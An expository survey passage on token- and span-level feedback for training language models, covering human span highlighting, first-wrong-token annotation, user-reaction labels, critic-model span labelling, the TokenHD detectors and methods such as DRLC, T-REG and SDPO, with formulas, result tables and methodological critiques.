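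The dataset has 277 annotated answers, with 1,303 disliked spans, 145 liked spans and 5,520 ticked reasons. On average, each answer has 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans, and each span has 3.8 reasons.

Llama then revises its own answer one disliked span at a time. An answer with five disliked spans produces six versions. Each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it and counts as the better of the two. A program checks the edit distances and discards a chain of versions if any step changes several separate places. The 1,303 disliked spans yield 1,303 pairs.

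This method does not label individual tokens. The training loss compares full responses, as in Xu and colleagues' reward model, and the position of a fault matters only because neighbouring versions are otherwise nearly identical. The edits between versions can also be large. Llama may change text outside the highlight, and in the paper's example it replaced one sentence about nacho toppings with two sentences totalling 51 words. Token labels derived from such an edit would cover many harmless words.

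### Three and a half extra seconds per span

Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they highlighted spans, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better answer. A pair has about 10.4 highlights (9.4 disliked and 1.0 liked), so the extra 36 seconds comes to about 3.5 seconds per highlight.

Nobody can select a passage, read about twenty possible reasons and tick four of them in 3.5 seconds. Annotators must have saved time elsewhere, probably on the final choice, which is easier once the faults of both answers are visible. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly explain that choosing between two long answers already requires careful reading and a mental list of their faults, so writing the list down takes little extra time.

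If the whole 455 seconds is counted toward the highlights, each one takes 44 seconds. A project that collects rankings anyway can use the lower figure. A project that wants only highlights has to count the reading time too, although its annotators could skip the comparison and read a single answer.

CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per preference pair, because two annotated answers yield one ranking and 9.4 rewritten pairs. They warn against simply counting pairs, and indeed training on all 1,303 pairs was hardly better than training on 277 of them.

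### Disagreement and the missing span lengths

All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, and that an annotator might well endorse another annotator's highlight if asked.

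That is a reasonable defence of the highlights as complaints, but the study did not test it, which it could have done by showing annotators each other's highlights. The defence also implies that unmarked passages may contain faults, as with the ESA spans in translation.

The length of the spans is uncertain. The paper's statistics list 115,000 highlighted words, an average of 79 for each of the 1,448 spans. A span of 79 words is about 105 tokens, enough for several sentences, and with labels that wide it would be hard to tell which words were at fault.

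But 115,000 words also come to 415 words per answer, with similar averages across the four kinds of source document, from 383 for news stories to 442 for research papers. These look like the lengths of complete answers, so the column probably counts all the words in the answers, not just the highlighted ones. The annotators could have highlighted nearly everything, but the guidelines told them to imagine directing another person to the problem as quickly as possible, which favours short highlights. If the column does count every word, the average span is shorter than 79 words, but the published totals don't show by how much.

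### Ratings after training on the rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pair and had four people and a GPT-4 evaluator compare the resulting models. The table gives the models' Elo ratings and, in brackets, the 95% interval for each model's difference from the best one.

| Training data | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
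| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| Ranked pairs of answers | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original and first rewrite | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
| 277 of the single steps | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
| All 1,303 single steps | 1634 | 1629 |

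The stepwise model leads the ranking model by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Its 22-point lead over the final-rewrite model corresponds to 53%. People made only 263 comparisons among the seven models, so the intervals for their ratings are wide. The human ratings barely confirm that the stepwise pairs beat the rankings, though GPT-4's ratings strongly support this. Neither set of ratings shows that single steps are better than one complete rewrite.

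The experiment lacks a control in which Llama rewrites its answers without any highlights. Language models can often improve a draft without help, so most of the gain could have come from Llama's rewriting, with little contribution from the annotators' highlights. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest having a model supply the highlights, but they have not tried it.

They tried four losses on each kind of pair, and DPO was best only for ranked answers. On the single steps, DPO could make training collapse. The two versions in such a pair share most of their text, so the loss depends mainly on a few tokens. Because DPO only widens the gap between the versions, both can become less likely, and over many updates probability can shift to tokens that appear in neither. The best loss for the rewrites was APO-down, a relative of APO-zero that also controls how the likelihood of each version moves.

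### Pointing at the first wrong token

Annotators can be far more precise if they have to find only one fault at a time. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool built at the Chinese company StepFun. An annotator reads up to the first inappropriate token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, the model continues from the corrected text, and the annotator reads on to the next fault.

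In the egg answer, the annotator would replace 38 with 36, and the model would then probably write 26 on its own, so nobody would have to judge the later error that followed from 38. Each correction yields one negative and one positive token at the same position. An edit-distance program would find the same pair for a substitution, but it would have to align the two texts first.

Three annotators tried the tool on 21 image descriptions. Their median time was 330 seconds, compared with 681 for editing a response by hand and 336 for ranking four responses. The average times were closer together, at 516 seconds with the tool, 711 for editing and 684 for ranking.

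In a separate test, each of 21 responses had four independent annotations. Pairs of annotators chose the same token 31% of the time and tokens within four places of each other 44% of the time. Random choices would agree 0.2% and 1.8% of the time. Asking annotators for the first fault, rather than any fault, probably increases agreement.

Some of this agreement may also come from the tool, which colours every token by its probability. One annotator said that checking improbable tokens first made the work faster. Annotators who do this could be more likely to choose the same token, and also to miss mistakes in tokens to which the model gave a high probability. StepFun's annotators have recorded about 388,000 corrections with the tool, but Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on the token-level corrections improves a model.

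### Users' reactions as labels

People who use a language model also comment on its work without being paid to. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found explicit feedback, such as a complaint, a thank-you or a repeated request, in about 30% of the chats they examined. When a language model extracted feedback automatically, only 43% of the passages it picked out were real feedback, and it found 58% of the real cases. Complaints outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1.

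Training on such reactions has had mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), it raised scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the mixed results to the evaluation. They had models revise criticised responses with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

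When only the revision with the comment had resolved the complaint, a language model judge preferred it only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The argument is weaker than these numbers suggest, because another language model decided whether each complaint was resolved, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

### Polarity labels for a coding agent

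Software engineers give clearer feedback than most users, because code either works or fails. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. These contain 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one user message and everything the assistant does in response.

A Qwen model labels each assistant response as positive, negative or neutral, based on what the user's next message implies about it. The label is negative if the user reports that a bug is still there, and positive if the user approves a plan and then asks the assistant to carry it out. It is neutral if the user makes a new request without comment or if the message is ambiguous. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

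The labelling model also records whether the user's verdict was fair. It labelled 98.9% of the verdicts reasonable, but this figure relies on a single model's assessment of both the engineer and the assistant.

Every token in a response gets that response's polarity, and a span is an unbroken stretch of tokens with the same polarity. Span boundaries therefore fall between rounds of the conversation rather than around the mistake. A coding assistant may run several commands and edit several files in one round, and a single complaint makes all of it negative. In one of the examples that guide the labelling model, the user approves of the formatting but says the sorting is wrong. The rule for mixed comments makes the whole response negative, including the code that produced the good formatting.

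Although these labels are attached to tokens, within one response they contain no more information than a sequence-level reward. But a conversation with several responses can have several labels, so training can penalise a failed attempt and still reinforce the successful one that followed.

### The span-level loss

The training method adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and so needs no preference pairs. For a span S, let

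r(S) = Σ [log p_θ(yₜ) − log p_ref(yₜ)],

summed over the tokens of S. Each probability depends on all the text before the token, and p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model before training. If r(S) is positive, the policy model has become more likely to write the span. Let z be a running average of r over recent spans, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). The loss is then

−σ(β(r(S) − z)) for a positive span,

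−σ(−β(r(S) − z)) for a negative span.

Lowering the loss makes positive spans more likely and negative spans less likely, relative to the average. The model learns to imitate the neutral tokens, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The loss pushes equally hard on every token in a span. The strength of the push on each token's log-probability is βσ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r(S) − z). With β at 0.01, the best value, and z at 0, the push on a negative span of 1,000 tokens starts at 0.0025. Once the average token has fallen to 61% of its original probability, r(S) is −500, u is −5, and the push is less than 3% of its initial strength. The penalty therefore fades as the tokens become less likely, unlike the one in the 2020 translation objective.

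### Results on coding tasks

The Qwen Team compared this method with two kinds of imitation. Plain fine-tuning imitates every response, whatever its polarity. The reweighted version gives positive tokens a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8, so it still imitates the negative tokens, but less strongly.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, plain fine-tuning solved 54.2% of the tasks, reweighting about 55.2% and the span-level loss 59.8%. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the scores were 41.8%, 44.4% and 47.8%, in the same order. The largest gain over plain fine-tuning was on the company's own benchmark, from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows instructions, most of the gain came from reweighting, which scored 67.0%, compared with 62.3% for plain fine-tuning and 67.4% for the span-level loss.

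Reweighting was very sensitive to the weight of the negative tokens.

| Weight of negative tokens | Average score on three versions of SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 | 41.8 |

Leaving out the criticised responses made the model worse. The Qwen Team infers that these responses still contain much worth learning, which is plausible if a response counts as criticised because of one complaint about sorting, even when the rest is sound. But the span-level loss lowers the probability of the same responses and does best when they have their full weight. The scores in the table also rise and fall in an odd order, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The span-level loss was also sensitive to its settings. Halving β lowered the three-benchmark average by 2.4 points, and doubling it lowered the average by 4.1.

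The gains on all five benchmarks are good evidence that the engineers' reactions are useful for training. They are weaker evidence that cutting conversations into spans helps, because the comparison changes the loss and keeps the labels the same. A comparison with ordinary KTO, using one label per conversation, would have shown what the spans add. The nearest experiment was plain fine-tuning without the failed and abandoned conversations, which brought no significant gain. But that method only removes bad examples and never trains the model to avoid them.

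## Language models marking faulty spans and scoring words

A language model can look for faults in far more answers than human annotators can, but it can't highlight them. Chat models only write text, so a program has to work out from that text which tokens of the answer are supposed to be faulty. Encoder models, an older kind of network, avoid the problem because they can output a label for every token they read. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sorted the methods that researchers had tried with chat models into three groups:

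- Tagging: the model copies the whole answer and puts tags around each faulty span, as in "3 boxes hold {38} eggs. Selling 10 leaves {28}."
- Indexing: the model gives positions, such as characters 14–15 and 41–42.
- Matching: the model quotes the faulty words, "38" and "28", and a program searches the answer for them.

Tagging and matching both require exact copying, but language models tend to fix typos, change capitals and even correct facts as they copy. If a model writes 36 while copying the faulty 38, the program can't place the label. Indexing requires counting characters, which models do badly because their input is split into tokens.

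Matching is also ambiguous when a quote occurs more than once. The quote "3" fits both the first word of the egg answer and the first digit of 38. The model can specify the occurrence, but then it has to count again. A quote also can't point to an omission. For missing words in a grammar test, Semin and colleagues had the model quote the word before the gap, and a program then moved the mark past that word.

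The methods also differ in how much the model has to write. Let n be the length of the answer in characters, m the number of spans and l their average length. In the formats that Semin and colleagues used, the output lengths are

tagging: n + 28m,

indexing: 17m,

matching: 13 + m(29 + l).

For an answer of 2,200 characters (roughly 500 tokens) with three faulty spans of 20 characters each, tagging takes 2,284 characters, matching takes 160 and indexing takes 51. The gap between tagging and matching narrows when faults are closer together. For the texts in the grammar test, which averaged 867 characters and 14 errors, the formulas give 1,262 characters for tagging and 481 for matching.

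### Forcing quotes to match the text

Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch method forces the model to quote the answer exactly. The model lists its spans in JSON, and a program restricts which tokens it can write inside each quote. The first token must occur in the answer. After that, the program allows only the answer's next token or a closing quotation mark. For example, after "38", the model can write "eggs" or end the quote, but it can't write "36". Because the model may split a word into different tokens when writing than when reading, the program also accepts any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text.

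LogitMatch needs the model's scores for every possible next token. It can't run on GPT-5-mini, for instance, because OpenAI doesn't provide those scores.

Semin and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks: finding names of people, places and organisations; finding grammatical errors; finding translation errors; and finding word patterns that often repeat, which is an artificial task. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, based on character overlap. A span counts only if its category is also right.

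| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation errors | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Indexing | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Indexing, with positions printed in the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Matching | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Matching, with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch, with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

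LogitMatch helped most on grammar, where the texts had spaces around punctuation that models tend to remove when quoting. Tagging was still the best method for grammar with every model. The improvement that Semin and colleagues report on names occurred only with Gemma 4, the strongest of the four open models. On names, the other three scored up to 3 points lower with LogitMatch than with ordinary matching.

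Finding translation errors is the task closest to labelling faulty tokens, and the choice of method made little difference to it. Even Gemma 4 scored only 14.2, or 32.5 when it didn't have to get the severity right. Scores are low partly because the annotators who made the reference marks often miss errors, but the main difficulty seems to be finding the faults rather than naming them.

Reasoning before answering made indexing much better. Qwen3-8B's score on names rose from 19.1 to 69.8, partly because it could number the characters one by one. But it sometimes used up its 16,384-token limit before answering.

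### Four critics and a repair step

When a critic model's scores are hidden, a program has to repair inexact quotes afterwards. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, May 2026) used such a repair step to build TokenHD, a set of small models that estimate how likely each token of a solution is to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to mathematical problems, and four critic models quoted every error they found.

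The critics had instructions to quote the solution exactly, but the two open models usually didn't, often because they changed the formatting of formulas or the line breaks. OpenAI's o4-mini then received the solution and the quotes, and returned the passages from the solution that best matched the quotes. A program accepted each passage that it could find in the solution and sent the others back, for up to three rounds.

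Before the repair, about 96% of GPT-4.1's quotes and 83% of o4-mini's matched the solution exactly, compared with 44% of QwQ-32B's and 27% of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's. After the repair, more than 96% of each critic's quotes matched, and the reported average rose from 64.25% to 98.10%.

These figures show that the repaired quotes occur in the solution, but not that o4-mini picked the passage the critic was referring to or the right occurrence of a repeated formula.

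Each token inside a repaired quote gets a 1 and every other token a 0. Each critic reads a solution several times, and its score for a token is the average over those readings. Min and colleagues first weighted all critics equally. They then chose the weights that brought the combined score closest to reference labels on a small validation set. These weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves almost no weight for the 8B model.

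Suppose o4-mini marks the 38 in the egg answer every time, GPT-4.1 half the time and the other two models never. An equal vote gives (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375, so 38 counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. The weighted vote gives 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, so 38 counts as faulty. With these weights, no token can reach 0.5 unless o4-mini marked it at least once, because the other three weights add up to 0.40.

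| Critics in the vote | F1 with equal weights | F1 with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.21 | 78.16 |
| Without the 8B model | 66.75 | 78.76 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only | 69.97 | 78.77 |

When the weights are fitted, the two open critics do not make the labels more accurate, so a project could leave them out. Keeping GPT-4.1 seems worthwhile, since detectors trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse than those trained on the weighted vote.

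### Training a small detector

The detectors are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They learned from about 49,000 solutions, after Min and colleagues had discarded those with a wrong answer but no marked error and those in which no token had a vote of at least 0.5. The target for each token is its weighted vote a, and the detector's output is s. The loss for one token is

ℓ = −u a log s − v (1 − a) log(1 − s),

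where u is the share of tokens with low votes and v the share with high votes. If 38 and 28 are the only faulty tokens of the egg answer's eleven, u is 9/11 and v is 2/11. The two faulty tokens then have a total weight of 18/11, and so do the nine others. Without the weights, a detector could get a low loss by calling nearly everything correct.

The weights also push the detector's scores above its teachers' votes. If 5% of the tokens are faulty, the loss for a token with a vote of 0.2 is lowest when the output is 0.83, well above the threshold. Taken literally, the published formula computes the two shares within each solution, so a solution without errors has a v of 0 and no effect on training, although Min and colleagues added such solutions on purpose. Their code may handle this case differently.

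GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels for the mathematical tests. The first two columns show F1 on wrong solutions, and the last shows the share of tokens in correct solutions that the model left unmarked.

| Model | Math-500 | AIME 2025 | Correct solutions, Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.45 | 48.92 | 99.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 43.95 | 40.14 | 99.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.05 | 56.18 | 99.78 |
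| GPT-4.1 | 46.60 | 56.24 | 98.56 |
| o4-mini | 71.39 | 76.09 | 99.93 |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.64 | 64.34 | 94.83 |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.55 | 68.88 | 98.71 |

Even the smallest detector beat three of the four critics it had learned from, and it scores all tokens in one pass without generating text. But it raised more false alarms. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, it would mark about 26, compared with about 6 for the 8B detector and fewer than one for o4-mini. Small differences in F1 mean little here, because another test in the same paper gives the 8B detector 60.73 on Math-500, almost 4 points lower.

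A detector used in reinforcement learning wouldn't need a threshold, since its outputs could serve directly as penalties. On the four mathematical benchmarks, the detector's output was higher for a random faulty token than for a random correct one 87–90% of the time.

### Code, step-level models and the reference labels

The 8B detector was trained only on mathematics, but it scored about as well on science and finance questions. It did worse on code until Min and colleagues added code to the training data.

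| Training data of the 8B detector | Math-500 | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.55 | 49.37 | 41.30 |
| Mathematics and code | 64.56 | 73.61 | 70.16 |
| Two separate detectors with their parameters averaged | 48.75 | 68.00 | 63.53 |

Performance also depends on which model wrote the solutions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, the F1 on Math-500 was 41.42. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the F1 only to 42.47, so a lack of such examples doesn't fully explain the weak performance.

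Min and colleagues also compared their detector with step-level reward models, which give one score to each reasoning step. The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 34.58 on Math-500, 30 points below the 8B detector. However, the comparison spreads each step's score evenly over its tokens. If 8 of a step's 40 tokens are faulty, a model that correctly rejects the step marks all 40, so its precision is 20% and its F1 can't exceed 33. Much of the gap therefore comes from scoring whole steps instead of individual tokens, and is weak evidence of which model is better at noticing errors.

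A smaller experiment suggests that marking faulty tokens is only slightly more useful than marking faulty paragraphs. GPT-4o-mini had three attempts to correct each of its wrong solutions. It corrected 16.9% without marks, 19.1% with the faulty paragraphs marked and 19.9% with the tokens that TokenHD flagged. Even the reference marks helped very little, raising the rate to 20.3%.

TokenHD's F1 scores measure agreement with labels from other models, which are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code and GPT-5 and o3 for everything else. OpenAI made GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, and o4-mini dominates the training labels, so part of the agreement may come from these models placing span boundaries similarly. Human raters gave the reference labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. But they rated existing labels with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an error that both they and Gemini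 missed wouldn't lower the rating.

The rubric for these raters also has contradictory rules for errors caused by earlier ones. Under one rule, raters mark both errors. Under another, they mark the later step only if it contains an additional, independent mistake. In the egg answer, 28 is faulty under the first rule but acceptable under the second.

### A critic's spans as rewards

Min and colleagues suggest that their detector could supply rewards for training but haven't tried it. An earlier method, DRLC, used a critic's quotes to supply such rewards. Cao, Shu and colleagues described it in January 2024 in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* and published the final version that November as *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*.

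The critic receives a description of the task, the policy model's text, usually three worked examples and, in some experiments, the text's overall reward. It quotes the shortest spans that help or harm the text. Each token in a helpful span gets a reward of +1, and each token in a harmful span gets −1. A weight, 0.2 in the sentiment experiment, scales these rewards down. The last token also receives the ordinary reward for the whole text, and PPO trains the policy model on the combined rewards.

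In one of the prompt's examples, a reviewer calls a film one of the worst in its genre, and the marked span is "the worst". If that span is two tokens, each gets −0.2. The marking is less precise in an example for toxic language, where a taxi driver drives away yelling a death threat and the marked spans include the harmless word "yelling".

The main experiments paired GPT-2 large as the policy model with GPT-3.5 as the critic.

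| Measure | PPO, one reward per text | PPO with critic's spans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (%) | 43.13 | 59.06 |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries (%) | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Reward model's score for summaries | 3.25 | 3.88 |

A weak model can also serve as its own critic. With Llama 2 7B as both policy model and critic, 3.7% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 12.5% under ordinary PPO. The average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.050 with DRLC and 0.081 with the sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues.

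These gains are large, but they may come from the critic's extra judgement as much as from the position of its marks. In the toxicity experiment, the critic's rewards alone worked better than the ordinary reward alone. Cao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of position by giving the critic's rewards to random tokens, and the improvement disappeared. But their program set the number of rewarded tokens using a running average over many texts, so harmless texts received about as many penalties as toxic ones. The control therefore removed the critic's information about which texts were toxic, as well as the positions of its marks. Shuffling the penalties within each text would have been a fairer test.

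The critic also needs enough information to judge what the final reward measures. Cao and colleagues trained one summariser on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The critic was given the score but not the human summary, so it couldn't identify which words would match, and its marks brought no clear improvement.

Later methods often avoid quotes. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), Yin, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on short, complete segments of text because they considered single tokens too small to assign rewards to. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about videos, uses a program to split the reasoning into sentences. A verifier then returns a list of scores between −1 and 1 in the same order as the sentences, so it never has to specify a span.

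*Grad2Reward* (2026) extracts token rewards from a judge model that gives only a verdict. The method calculates how strongly each token influenced the probability of that verdict and divides the overall reward among the tokens in proportion. But the shares are all positive, so when a response gets a good verdict, its faulty tokens also receive some credit.

### Relevance grades for search queries

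Some short texts are worth grading word by word. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, from November 2024, describes a system at Microsoft that suggests search queries based on a user's history. Llama 3 70B gave each word of a suggested query a 2 if it was relevant or a 1 if it was irrelevant, and gave a 0 to commas and other tokens to ignore. It also graded the query as a whole.

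A smaller reward model learned to predict these grades. One part of its loss compares each token's predicted grade with Llama's, and the other compares the average predicted grade over the tokens with the grade of the whole query. Relevant and irrelevant words are rarely equally common, so training leaves out some tokens to keep the ratio between 1:3 and 3:1.

The grades then become rewards for PPO. In the published formula, even an irrelevant word earns 1, so the policy model can collect more reward by writing more, as in the *TLCR* experiment without negative rewards. To prevent this, the system multiplies the reward of the token at position i by

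1 / (1 + e^(α(i − L) − 6)),

where L is a suggested length. With α at 1, a token at position L keeps 99.8% of its reward, a token six places later keeps half, and a token twelve places later keeps almost nothing. With α at 0.5, the decline took twice as many tokens, and the queries still became too long.

The main measure is the share of test cases in which the suggested query suits the user's history.

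| Test data | PPO, one reward per query (%) | PPO, token rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public AOL search logs | 47.65 | 50.00 |
| Company logs, first period | 85.05 | 88.85 |
| Company logs, second period | 87.50 | 91.45 |

Each test used about 2,000 cases. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors on the AOL data, but more than three on the company's logs. With a second scoring prompt, the gains on the company's logs fell to about 2 points. A Llama 70B model was also the judge in all these tests, so they show that the policy model learned to match Llama's relevance judgments. They provide no evidence that users preferred the new queries, although the company has deployed the system.

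Some search systems need no grader because the policy model writes a document's identifier instead of a query. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes one, OneSearch-V2, which sets the reward at each position by checking whether the identifier so far matches the correct one. After a mismatch, it limits how much later tokens can contribute, since they can no longer lead to the correct document.

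### Token rewards from two opposite prompts

Word grades require a model to write out a verdict on every word. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, published in December 2024, obtained token rewards without any writing. They gave a model the same answer under two prompts. One asks for a similar answer that is better, meaning more helpful, correct, coherent and concise. The other asks for a similar answer that is worse. As in RLMEC, the model then reads the original answer in the place where the rewrite would go, and a program records the probability of each token. The reward is

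r = σ(log(p₊ / p₋)) − 0.5 = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) − 0.5,

where p₊ is the token's probability under the "better" prompt, p₋ is its probability under the "worse" prompt, and σ is the same function as in the Qwen Team's span-level loss. Rewards therefore lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

If 38 has a probability of 0.05 under the first prompt and 0.30 under the second, its reward is 0.05 / 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.36. If "hold" has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, its reward is 0.01. As in on-policy distillation, an unusual word gets a reward of 0 if it is equally unlikely both times.

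The method needs two passes through the model for each answer, but no reference solution or trained rewriter. Working without them limits the errors it can find. Maniparambil and colleagues found that models rarely detect a reasoning error while scoring, even with the correct solution in the prompt, and this method gives the model only an instruction to improve the answer.

Perhaps for this reason, Zhou and colleagues used the token rewards only as a supplement to DPO. For both responses in a preference pair, they added the term

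−α w β Σ rₜ log p(yₜ),

which makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. α sets the strength of the term, and β is DPO's own scaling constant. The weight w is close to 1 while the policy model still favours the worse response, and falls towards 0 as it learns to favour the better one.

The table shows how often a judge preferred the answers of the trained Llama 3 8B to those of a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length.

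| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| The same without w | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| The same with token rewards from a DPO model | 49.8 | 36.9 |
| DPO plus imitation of the better response | 46.0 | 32.7 |

Without the weight w, most of the benefit disappeared, possibly because the term's penalties, like those of the 2020 translation objective, never fade by themselves. The weight limits the damage by shrinking the term once the pair is in the right order.

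The gains were smaller with other starting models. With Gemma 2 9B, T-REG scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 points higher on Arena-Hard. A rival method that trains with PPO on token rewards from a DPO model scored 63.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.2 for T-REG.

Zhou and colleagues admit they never measured the accuracy of their token rewards. They show three examples in which the trained model's implicit rewards have the right sign, and explain that no benchmark for token rewards existed at the time. They also didn't test random token rewards, so it isn't certain that the improvement depends on which tokens the two prompts single out.

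### Feedback in place of a rewriting prompt

In 2026, researchers began to replace the vague request for a better answer with concrete information about what went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO in January. The policy model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program it wrote. The same model then scores its answer again with the feedback in the prompt. The advantage of each token is

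A = log p(token, with feedback) − log p(token, without feedback).

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model assigned lower probability to its original answer, mainly at the faulty spot, even though the prompt contained no correct version.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and it needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. An error message often shows the faulty line, which helps the model find it. When the only feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong, Hübotter and colleagues used one of the model's successful answers as feedback for its failed ones. SDPO then averaged 70.2% over five science and tool-use tasks, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO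 did better on biology with both models they tested.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) applies the comparison of two prompts to training with several rewards. In its main example, a model writes a database query that has the right format but selects the wrong column. Ordinary training adds the rewards together, so if the credit for the format outweighs the penalty for the column, the whole query becomes more likely, including the wrong column.

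The new method scores the query twice for each reward, once with that reward's information in the prompt and once without it. Tokens whose predictions change most receive most of that reward's advantage, so the penalty falls mainly on the column and the credit on the formatting tags. The two prompts determine only how the reward is distributed across tokens, while a separate check of the query determines whether it is positive or negative. In T-REG, the two prompts determine both whether a token is good or bad and how much it matters.

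## Errors written into correct text

A critic model has to find errors before it can mark them, and it misses many. If a language model instead writes errors into a correct text, the changes show where the errors are, so nobody has to search for them or judge the result.

Suppose the egg answer is correct: "3 boxes hold 36 eggs. Selling 10 leaves 26." A model asked to insert a wrong number returns "3 boxes hold 38 eggs. Selling 10 leaves 26." The 38 gets a bad label and the other ten tokens get good ones. Unchanged tokens are labeled good, rather than neutral as in a correction, because the original text was correct. The labels are wrong if the original already contained a mistake, or if the model only rephrased something.

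The damaged answer also contradicts itself, since 38 − 10 isn't 26. A policy model that had written 38 would probably have continued with 28. An error inserted on its own causes no later errors, so the labels are cleaner, but the text is less like what a model would write.

### Six types of error in Wikipedia passages

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built a dataset of texts with inserted errors to train FAVA, a model that finds and corrects factual errors. They started from about 30,000 Wikipedia passages and 5,000 question-answer pairs. ChatGPT rewrote the passages as blog posts, speeches, text messages and other genres. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted six types of error, one type at a time, because ChatGPT confused the types when inserting several at once.

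| Type of error | Share of inserted errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or other entity | 21.2 |
| Wrong relation, such as a reversed verb | 19.9 |
| Sentence that contradicts the source | 15.3 |
| Invented person, thing or event | 14.6 |
| Opinion | 14.1 |
| Claim that nobody can verify | 14.9 |

The models put tags around everything they inserted or removed, so extracting the labels requires no alignment. The Wikipedia passages have 3.1 errors each on average. The dataset cost about $3,000, or less than nine cents per example. By comparison, Mishra and colleagues paid annotators $3.50 to mark the errors in each real model response, which took about ten minutes.

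Annotators also rated the inserted errors in 50 examples for realism. A passage scored 2 if all its errors were realistic, 1 if at least half were, and 0 otherwise. The average was 1.36, compared with 0.9 when a model inserted all the errors at once.

### A classifier that goes back to writing

Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), from July 2026, uses this dataset to make summaries more faithful to their source documents. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues call it off-policy because the policy model learns from texts that other models wrote (*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*).

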